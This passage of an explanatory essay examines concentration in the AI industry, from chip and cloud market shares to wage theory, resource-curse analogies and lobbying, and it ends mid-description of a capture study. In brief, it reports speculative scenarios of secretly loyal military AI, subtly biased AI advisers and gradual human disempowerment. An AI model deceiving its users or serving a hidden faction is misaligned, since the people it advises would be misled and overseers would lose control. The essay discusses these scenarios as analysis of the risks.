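# Can AI governance check concentrated economic power, and who should take part in the debate?

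## What is concentrated economic power in AI, and what counts as a check on it?

Concentrated economic power is control by a few owners or firms over the money, computing capacity, data and markets on which others depend. A company can hold this power without being a monopolist if others cannot easily do without what it owns. In artificial intelligence (AI), the holders are mostly large American technology companies, along with a few chip manufacturers in East Asia and the investors behind them. AI governance means the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI. People disagree about whether it can restrain these companies and about who should take part in the debate. Technical specialists have done most of the work in AI safety, the research and policy field that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some people want investors,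 workers and the wider public to have a larger role in it.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, presents concentration as a problem of accountability as well as monopoly, because a few corporate boards could make decisions that shape AI for everyone.

### The layers and their owners

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the supply chain behind AI products into five layers. At the bottom are the chips that do the calculations. Above them is infrastructure, which consists of data centres and the cloud services through which their owners rent out computing capacity. Next come training data and the tools for handling it, then foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks), and finally the applications people use, such as chatbots and coding assistants.

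Nvidia, an American chip designer, leads the bottom layer. Its products made up 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4 per cent, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals. In the same quarter it took a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A buyer who switches from Nvidia to a competitor may therefore still depend on TSMC.

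Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 26, 19 and 16 per cent of the cloud services market in the third quarter of 2026. The market was worth $167.7 billion that quarter, 55 per cent more than a year before, according to Synergy Research Group's figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The three companies' combined share has fallen slightly from the 63 per cent in Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives Oracle and Alibaba 4 per cent each and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, 3 per cent. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have 2 per cent each.

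Cloud revenue shows only roughly who owns AI computing capacity, or compute, because some owners use most of their capacity themselves. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google owned the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

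Some of the best-known AI model developers own very little computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. By the median estimate, OpenAI used the most compute of the five at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five together probably used under half of the world's supply, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent.

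Market shares are harder to measure for data and applications. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the risks in these areas as exclusive data partnerships, default settings and the bundling of AI with products customers already use. All three favour firms that already have many users.

Investment comes from largely the same companies. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and the OECD cites a March 2026 forecast of $660 billion for 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Developers also raise money from their suppliers. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Frost and colleagues found that the largest listed US firms accounted for nearly 70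 per cent of AI producers' investment deals with model companies in 2020–24. Valuations were already high in spring 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, according to the AI Now Institute (2025), an American research institute critical of the industry. Both have raised a good deal more since.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often summarise a market in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

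HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is a firm's share in per cent. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share, so the index separates a market with one giant and many small firms from a market of equals.

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission's merger guidelines, issued in December 2023, call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the agencies would presume that the merger harms competition.

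The same sum can be calculated for the AI industry, but the published shares are incomplete, so most results are minimums. The table includes a forecast for 2027 by the research firm DIGITIMES, reported in 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). The forecast counts the number of AI chips, regardless of their computing power.

| Market and measure | Largest shares (per cent) | Index |
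|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5 | at least 5,256 |
| AI computing power shipped, second quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 62.5, Google 25.4 | at least 4,551 |
| AI chips by unit, 2027 forecast | Nvidia 33, Google about 31, Amazon about 12 | at least 2,200, roughly |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26, Microsoft 19, Google 16 | about 1,340 to 1,390 |

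Chips are far above the American threshold on all of these measures, though how far depends heavily on what one counts. Cloud services fall below it, partly because of how the market is defined. The OECD cites a combined share of 74 per cent for the three largest providers in 2023, well above Synergy's numbers, and says that determining whether concentration harms competition requires further analysis of how the firms behave.

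The index also treats every firm as a separate rival, which is a significant limitation in this industry. The cloud calculation counts Anthropic as an independent competitor with a 2 per cent share, although Amazon and Google are among its investors and rent it the machines it runs on.

### Is the industry open or closed?

The OECD calls the evidence on concentration in AI mixed. Chips and cloud infrastructure are structurally concentrated, because fixed costs are high, development takes years and large producers have lower unit costs. Models look less concentrated. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and the price of a given quality of model fell by nearly 80 per cent. The OECD also tracks the best performance available at each price, which it calls the AI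 Economic Frontier. The number of developers on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a developer typically stays on it for only a few months.

A developer can reach that frontier with a cheap model of middling quality, so a place on it does not make a company a frontier developer in the usual sense. Falling prices per unit of text do not guarantee cheaper AI either, since agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) process far more text per task. The OECD still describes the model market as highly oligopolistic and expects the structural risks to intensify. It singles out selective access to the best models as one of these risks. Its example is Anthropic, which released its Mythos models only to a chosen group of companies for cybersecurity reasons, and so may have given them a commercial advantage.

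The AI Now Institute draws the opposite conclusion about the same industry. It argued that the main players in June 2025 were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, even though a crop of challengers had seemed about to disrupt the market in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic, it added, depended on larger backers. The institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that bigger models need more compute, which developers get by partnering with cloud companies, so the cloud companies earn money whichever developer is ahead. On this view, the same large firms can gain in every layer of the industry even if a new developer takes the lead every few months.

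Figures from 2026 partly support this argument and partly count against it. Amazon's cloud share fell by three points in a year. JPMorgan estimates, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading developers dropped to 39 per cent, from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025. These losses would be unexpected if incumbents were simply permanent. But much of the lost ground went to Google, another giant, which gained three points in cloud services, is Nvidia's main challenger by computing power and owns one of the five leading labs. Amazon's cloud revenue also grew by 39 per cent even as its share shrank. A longer trend supports the argument too. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed US firms were each active in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four.

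The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the OECD's best evidence of openness concerns who makes the leading model at a given price, while AI Now's argument concerns who owns the infrastructure every model runs on. The OECD's figures are more useful to a business choosing a chatbot. Ownership matters more when asking who could refuse compute to a developer, or who will still have money if several developers fail, and on those questions the evidence favours AI Now.

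### Three kinds of power

Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. In January 2025, Google added its Gemini AI features to the business version of Workspace, its office software, and raised the price. The AI Now Institute cites this as an example of cloud companies locking in customers. The price rise alone is weak evidence of lock-in, because the product also changed. To settle the question, we would need to know how many customers objected but stayed anyway.

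Companies also use lobbying and political spending to influence the people who write or enforce the rules. In Virginia, a state with many data centres, the electricity utility Dominion Energy spent $650,000 backing a candidate for attorney general, according to AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power*. The attorney general's duties include holding utilities to account for harm to their customers.

Structural power is the influence a business has, even without lobbying, because governments depend on its investment, jobs or services. Frost and colleagues report that the largest AI firms made 21 per cent of all capital expenditure by listed non-financial companies in the United States in 2024, and that AI-related investment came to about 4.9 per cent of the country's GDP in 2025. AI companies produced over 80 per cent of US stock market gains in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, and shares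 make up nearly 30 per cent of American households' net worth. A minister or regulator considering a rule that would slow the building of data centres can work out its effect on growth and pensions without hearing from any company.

Structural power makes it more damaging for a government to act against a firm, but a determined government can still do so. China tightened its antitrust and data rules for technology companies, and the companies' market value has fallen significantly since 2020.

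### Four tests for a check

A check is an arrangement that lets someone independent of a company find out what it does and make it change course. Concentrated power can be checked, as when a regulated electricity monopoly has to submit its prices to a public commission. A market with many competitors may still lack a check. Customers who switch to a cheaper AI model cost the seller money, but they don't learn how it trained the model they left and have no say in what it trains next.

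The first of four tests that follow from that definition is whether the checking party gets the information it needs. Outsiders often lack even basic facts about AI companies. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, so Epoch AI has to infer the others' capacity from power figures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

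Whether a party can check a company's power depends partly on its independence from that company. Amazon and Google presumably know a good deal about Anthropic's plans, and either could hurt it badly by withholding chips. But they also profit when Anthropic grows, so they are unlikely to use that leverage for anyone else's benefit.

One test of a check on a company's power is whether it can impose consequences. A critical report may embarrass a company, but a regulator who can block a merger or refuse a permit influences its decisions. Fines have to be very large to do the same. The five biggest US technology firms were expected to spend an average of $132 billion each on capital projects in 2026, and a $1 billion fine is less than 1 per cent of that.

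To count as a check, an arrangement has to survive pressure from the company, its investors or a new government. If people follow a rule only until it becomes expensive, it doesn't restrain them when it matters.

American electricity regulation, which directly affects data centres, includes an arrangement that meets some tests better than others. AI Now Institute counts 20 states that have authorised payments to individuals and groups who represent the public in utility cases. California's programme had awarded over $3 million to 14 recipients as of 2025. Such a group can usually request documents from the utility and does not work for it, so it does fairly well on information and independence. It cannot impose consequences on the utility directly and has to persuade the commission to do so. The arrangement does worst at withstanding pressure. Some state laws let private companies challenge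 these participants and have them excluded before proceedings begin, and legislators who might change those laws have to consider how companies will spend money in the next election.

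## Will AI concentrate wealth and power further?

No company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, and large companies still depend on many people. They need employees to do the work and customers with money to spend, and the governments that host them need taxpayers. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will end this dependence and leave the owners of the best systems with far more power than any company has now. Rose Hadshar (2025) sets out the reasoning in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to spend their careers on.

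### From automation to political power

The argument that AI will concentrate wealth and power further starts with work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as spinning or milling, and people moved to other ones. AI could take over many kinds of work at once, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Nobody knows when this might happen. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every human task by 2047. When the question was about every human occupation, the date was 2116, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

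If machines can do a company's work, more of its revenue goes to the machines' owners and less to employees. Besides losing pay, workers would lose leverage over their employers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone leading an undertaking that large needs staff who are at least willing to go along with it. Someone who used AI systems instead of staff would not need that consent. Those with the best systems would gain most, and companies already use some models that they have not released to the public.

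AI might take over AI research. A developer whose systems can do research gets better systems, which then do the research faster. If two developers each double their capability every four months and one is four months ahead, the leader stays twice as capable as its rival. Its advantage grows only if each doubling takes less time than the last, which could happen if the systems are speeding up the research. 80,000 Hours thinks a company might gain a lasting lead this way, but also that the acceleration might fade and let others catch up.

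The argument depends much more on automation than on this runaway lead. Automation would shift income to owners, and leaders would need fewer people's cooperation, even if ten developers stayed level with each other. A runaway lead would determine whether the power went to a whole class of owners or to a single company or government.

80,000 Hours describes several ways such an advantage could turn into political control. A small group could seize a government using military AI systems secretly loyal to the group. A company could become rich enough to ignore existing institutions. Its owners could also make it hard for others to see what was happening, for instance through AI advisers that gave everyone slightly biased advice. The profile calls the economic routes quite speculative, and a coup using loyal AI systems is also quite speculative. The shift of income from workers to owners is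 easier to examine because economists have a standard way to calculate it.

### How machines and workers divide income

The result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists often assume that it is constant and write output as

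Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, σ is the elasticity and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If firms pay for each input according to what the last unit of it adds to output, then capital's share of income, s, follows from

s/(1 − s) = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income, so the ratio on the left is 40/60, or 0.667. Capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 1/2, and the ratio rises by a factor of √100 = 10, to 6.67. Capital's share is now 6.67/7.67, or about 87 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.00667 and capital's share drops below 1 per cent.

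The formula also gives total output and wages, compared with where they started:

| Elasticity | Capital's share | Output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 per cent | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 40 per cent | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 87 per cent | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98.5 per cent | 41 times | unchanged |

Wages don't fall in any of these cases. With an elasticity of 2, workers earn more than four times as much as before, but capital owners' income grows 46-fold. In this model, more capital makes workers poorer only if the technology also changes, for example by letting a machine do a person's job ever more cheaply. The economist David Ricardo came to believe that the machinery of the Industrial Revolution was hurting workers in this way. Krugman explains that technology can lower wages even as GDP rises if it raises demand for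 capital and cuts demand for labour, and that economists still debate whether this happened in Britain.

Most estimates put the elasticity well below one, according to Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that a literature review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies reached a similar conclusion for the United States. They illustrate why the figure is low with the example of a worker with two hands, who gains little from a third hammer. As equipment accumulates, there are soon too few people to use it, so its returns fall and the people become more valuable.

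AI could change this because a robot could operate other machines in place of a worker. If robots can also build and repair robots, owners can keep adding capital without running out of workers. The existing estimates are good evidence about the past, but economists made them in economies where nearly every machine needed people, so they are weak evidence about an economy with such robots.

### Would the richest end up owning everything?

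In their essay, Trammell and Patel respond to Thomas Piketty, a French economist who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war intervenes. Rich people save more and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital used to raise wages and lower returns, but they expect him to be right once AI can replace labour.

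Trammell and Patel start from how unequally Americans own capital. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Company shares would gain more, and the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of household-held publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

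Inequality might then keep rising, because the people who saved most would pull away from the rest, and wages would no longer rise to correct it. Large investors can also buy into private companies that small savers can't. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Poor countries have been catching up by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, but cheap labour would no longer be an advantage.

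Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100 per cent. If machines and people are imperfect substitutes, labour's share falls to zero only if capital keeps outgrowing labour forever. Investors will keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress makes old equipment obsolete sooner, which raises the return investors need. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine has to return more than 33 per cent, however many there are. If returns drop below that, capital stops growing, perhaps when it takes 70 or 80 per cent of income.

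Albrecht makes a good case against the extreme outcome but does much less to answer the worry about power, since a rise from 40 to 80 per cent would still double the owners' share of a much bigger economy. He also questions Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a global progressive tax on capital, because he expects it to discourage investment and so lower wages.

In a comment on the essay, a self-described co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on AI and human influence, objected that today's rich may not keep their capital either. On this view, rapid change would create new kinds of assets, and AI systems would know far more about them than human investors. People as a whole, including the families who own most capital now, would then lose control of it.

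### A government that no longer needs its citizens

People most obviously influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people also have influence because institutions can't function without their work, and that this source of influence may matter more. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law.

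AI could weaken each of these ties at about the same time. Taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages. With automated surveillance and weapons, a government would need fewer people to keep control and could detect a protest movement before it grew. Officials might come to rely on AI to draft and even interpret laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a coup or a sudden rebellion by AI systems. Elections might continue and living standards might rise while citizens gradually lost influence over the government. In a worse case, people would struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses could make more profitable use of the same resources.

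Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. When AI does the work, the first reason disappears. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government would have less to gain from paying for schools.

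Drago and Laine acknowledge that governments don't follow economic incentives alone, but they think incentives prevail in the long run. In their example, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of warriors in chariots could have bronze weapons, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Iron weapons were cheap enough for mass armies, and power and wealth became more widely spread. The example is reasonable support for a tendency over centuries, but much weaker support for a prediction about the next few decades, when existing constitutions and habits will still matter.

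Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people who expected to lose their jobs or influence would organise and fight back, and that the conflict could slow the spread of AI or send it in a different direction. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that companies which profit from automation can spend the proceeds on influencing politicians and public opinion, so resistance gets harder as automation advances. Jedlička is right that resistance makes the outcome less certain, but he doesn't show that the public would win.

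### Are AI profits like oil money?

Both arguments compare the future with rentier states, whose governments rely mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. Many economists and political scientists believe that such countries tend to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but where an estimated 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

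Congo has also had a long history of war, which could explain both the poverty and the lack of other industries. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte. They found that countries with abundant resources tended to have better growth and institutions. They argued that conflict and weak institutions make a country dependent on its resources, because little else can develop there. If so, much of the apparent resource curse comes from these problems causing dependence, rather than dependence causing the problems.

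Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested the political claim by following individual countries over time, from 1800 to 2006 according to a reply by Andersen and Ross. In a 2008 draft, Haber and Menaldo reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy or less complete transitions to it. The final version, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), criticises earlier studies for comparing countries that may differ in unmeasured ways.

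Other specialists remained convinced that oil does political damage. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The two sides disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power, but their research gives less reason to think that it would turn a well-established democracy into a dictatorship. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already quite democratic avoided the harm. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, has put the proceeds into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

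Dictatorships with similar oil income can also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

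The oil comparison therefore suggests that independent income allows a government to neglect its people but doesn't always lead it to, since strong institutions or the fear of revolt can prevent this. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are, already has elections and courts, which puts it closer to Norway's position than to Congo's.

AI also differs from oil in ways that make the comparison too optimistic. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. They also have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, whereas AI would not run out. Drago and Laine think better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolt much less threatening, which would remove the pressure that Eibl and Hertog believe worked in Oman. No country has yet been through this, so studies of oil can't settle how much protection a democracy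 would keep.

### What could keep power spread out?

Competition between developers is already driving prices down, as the OECD's figures on the falling cost of models show. Lower prices pass some of the gains from AI on to customers and make it harder for developers to earn monopoly profits. 80,000 Hours adds that good AI available to everyone could even narrow the differences in what people can do. But the customers who gain are not always workers. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the gains from railways went to people who traded goods over them, not to the railways' owners or engineers. If AI follows this pattern, fierce competition could keep OpenAI's profits low while still increasing the income of people who own land, factories or energy.

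Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a single company to decide who gets to use AI. They also limit what a developer can charge for a closed model of similar quality. Users still need chips to run them, so they do less to spread power in the concentrated hardware business. However, 80,000 Hours notes that wide access to very capable systems could help someone make biological weapons, and that a sole developer would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. It does not conclude that monopoly is safer, because the race to become the monopolist could itself be dangerous.

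Human work may remain valuable if AI can do most of a job but not all of it. When one part of production becomes very cheap, people tend to spend more on the parts that haven't, and wages there can rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could increase in such an economy. But they point out that this protection would fail, even if machines didn't take every job, if customers regarded the machine-made version as a good enough substitute. A few people might still pay to watch human athletes, while most of the money went elsewhere.

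Unlike these economic protections, citizens keep their votes when they lose their jobs. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in a democracy with full automation. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and many voters regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Their argument assumes that elections still work. 80,000 Hours worries that election cycles could be too slow to keep up with rapid change, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the results.

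Trammell and Patel suggest that people without jobs could still have political leverage through their ability to cause destruction, which AI might give to more people. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would want to control a dangerous population more tightly. This reply is convincing because a threat that gives the government a reason to watch everyone is a poor substitute for a vote or a job the government needs done.

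### Wages and jobs so far

Workers' share of American income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Capital's share in rich countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel, but has recently reached as much as 44 per cent in American businesses outside farming, which would leave 56 per cent for labour. The rise is smaller across the whole economy, and the figure doesn't show how much of it, if any, came from AI.

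Signs of change are clearer among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This fits the suggestion in the 80,000 Hours profile that companies may automate entry-level office jobs first. As the paper's title suggests, though, the gap has not become a general loss of work. The gap also doesn't show whether those affected found other jobs, or whether their employers' savings went to shareholders, older colleagues or customers.

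Even a large change in technology could take a long time to show up in national income. Suppose the elasticity has already jumped to 2 and capital grows 3 per cent a year faster than labour. Over ten years, capital's share would rise from 40 per cent to just under 44 per cent, a small change compared with its past movements between 20 and 40 per cent. At that pace, capital would take about 156 years to grow a hundredfold relative to labour. The alarming results in the earlier table depend on capital growing far faster than it normally does, so today's income figures cannot confirm them or rule them out.

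Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the corporate tax share rose towards those levels, it would show that governments were depending less on workers. Norway's record suggests that a government can get about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and still serve its citizens.

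## How do AI companies influence the rules meant to restrain them?

A government that depends on AI companies for investment and tax revenue may go easy on them without being asked, and the companies also ask for leniency in many ways. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Economists developed the theory decades before AI regulation began.

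### Why five firms can outweigh 250 million people

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known account of how industries influence their own regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry might want regulation because a government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors or fix prices. In return, the industry can offer politicians votes and money. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Dickinson expects the same with AI, arguing in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that large technology companies will probably shape the laws meant to control them.

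In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson, another American economist, had already offered an explanation for why voters would put up with this even though they have far more votes than any industry. A large group has trouble organising because each member benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting alone although all would gain more by acting together.

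Firms can have a reason to organise against a rule when hardly any individual has a reason to organise for it, even if the public would gain more than the firms would lose. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $1 billion each, or $5 billion in total, and bring 250 million people $40 each, or $10 billion in total. Suppose also that either side could change the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points with a $50 million campaign. Lowering the chance by that much is worth $100 million to each firm, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Raising it by that much is worth $1 billion to the public, but only $4 to each person. If everyone gave 20 cents, they would all come out ahead. But each person would benefit without giving if the others paid, and would achieve nothing by giving 20 cents alone.

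On this argument, wide support for regulation may not be enough to produce it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But the public sometimes wins. Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects and deaths, led to much stricter drug regulation after the 1960s. In 2021, during the Covid pandemic, campaigners pressed the US government to change its position on temporarily waiving international patent rules, and it did so despite the drug industry's power. In both cases many people could already see the harm, which made organising easier than Olson's theory would suggest.

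### Five channels of influence

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues, whose work Birhane and colleagues cite, published interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. They asked what would count as capture in American AI policy, which parts of the industry were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels most often:

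| Channel | What it means | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Pressing officials to adopt a position | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or releasing information selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
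| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The counts reflect what a small group of specialists had in mind two years ago and don't measure how well each channel works. An expert could easily notice public agenda-setting more often than a private conversation.

The press helps set the political agenda. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 news articles about AI in which journalists quoted companies far more than anyone else, and no civil society group was among the 25 most-quoted sources. In a separate analysis of the *New York Times*, 67 per cent of quotes came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Journalists tended to call the industry's people "experts" and its critics "sceptics". Politicians who follow this coverage will hear a lot about what companies consider urgent.

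Regulators also need technical knowledge, and the companies have most of it. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture need not involve corruption. Officials who know less about a complicated technical question than the firms they regulate find it hard not to defer to them. He also thinks that the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, have hired able experts. Deference is therefore not inevitable. But Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the British institute often does not publish its test results or reveal whether companies acted on them, so the public has to take much of its work on trust.

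Companies fund much of the research that regulators might consult. They pay for doctoral programmes and joint grants, and they employ academics who still publish under their university's name. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. Large technology companies also sponsor the conference on fairness and accountability where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper on capture, so sponsorship doesn't stop all criticism. It has more influence over which questions researchers can afford to study. Yew and Judge describe an example from farming. When American officials proposed closer scrutiny of the power imbalance between chicken companies and farmers, meat industry groups funded research which concluded that the rules would cost the industry more than $1 billion over five years.

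A company that hires former officials gains their contacts and their understanding of how a ministry works. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer. Officials who hope for such a job may also treat a potential employer leniently while in office, though that is very hard to prove in any single case.

Lobbying is the most familiar channel. Yew and Judge report that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Birhane and colleagues report that companies in the European Union's lobbying arena have lobbied more on technology laws than on any other kind of law. Some of the same companies and their executives also spend heavily on elections.

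Birhane and colleagues offer evidence from Brussels that lobbying worked, which a rise in lobbying alone doesn't show. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft, got weaker with each version until its human rights protections became optional. The European Commission also took up the industry's call to "simplify" the EU's AI Act before the Act was fully in force. These outcomes match what companies wanted, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns against treating such a match as proof of regulatory capture. The Commission may have wanted faster growth for its own reasons. Proving capture would require showing that the Commission would have decided differently without the industry's pressure.

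### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to bring these examples together. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They also read earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, and listed 27 capture mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure within the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The list includes familiar tactics such as lobbying and bribery, and less obvious ones such as recruiting small businesses to oppose a rule.

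The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing relevant stories. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. The team sampled them from 181 relevant articles, which it had narrowed down from 24,629 search results.

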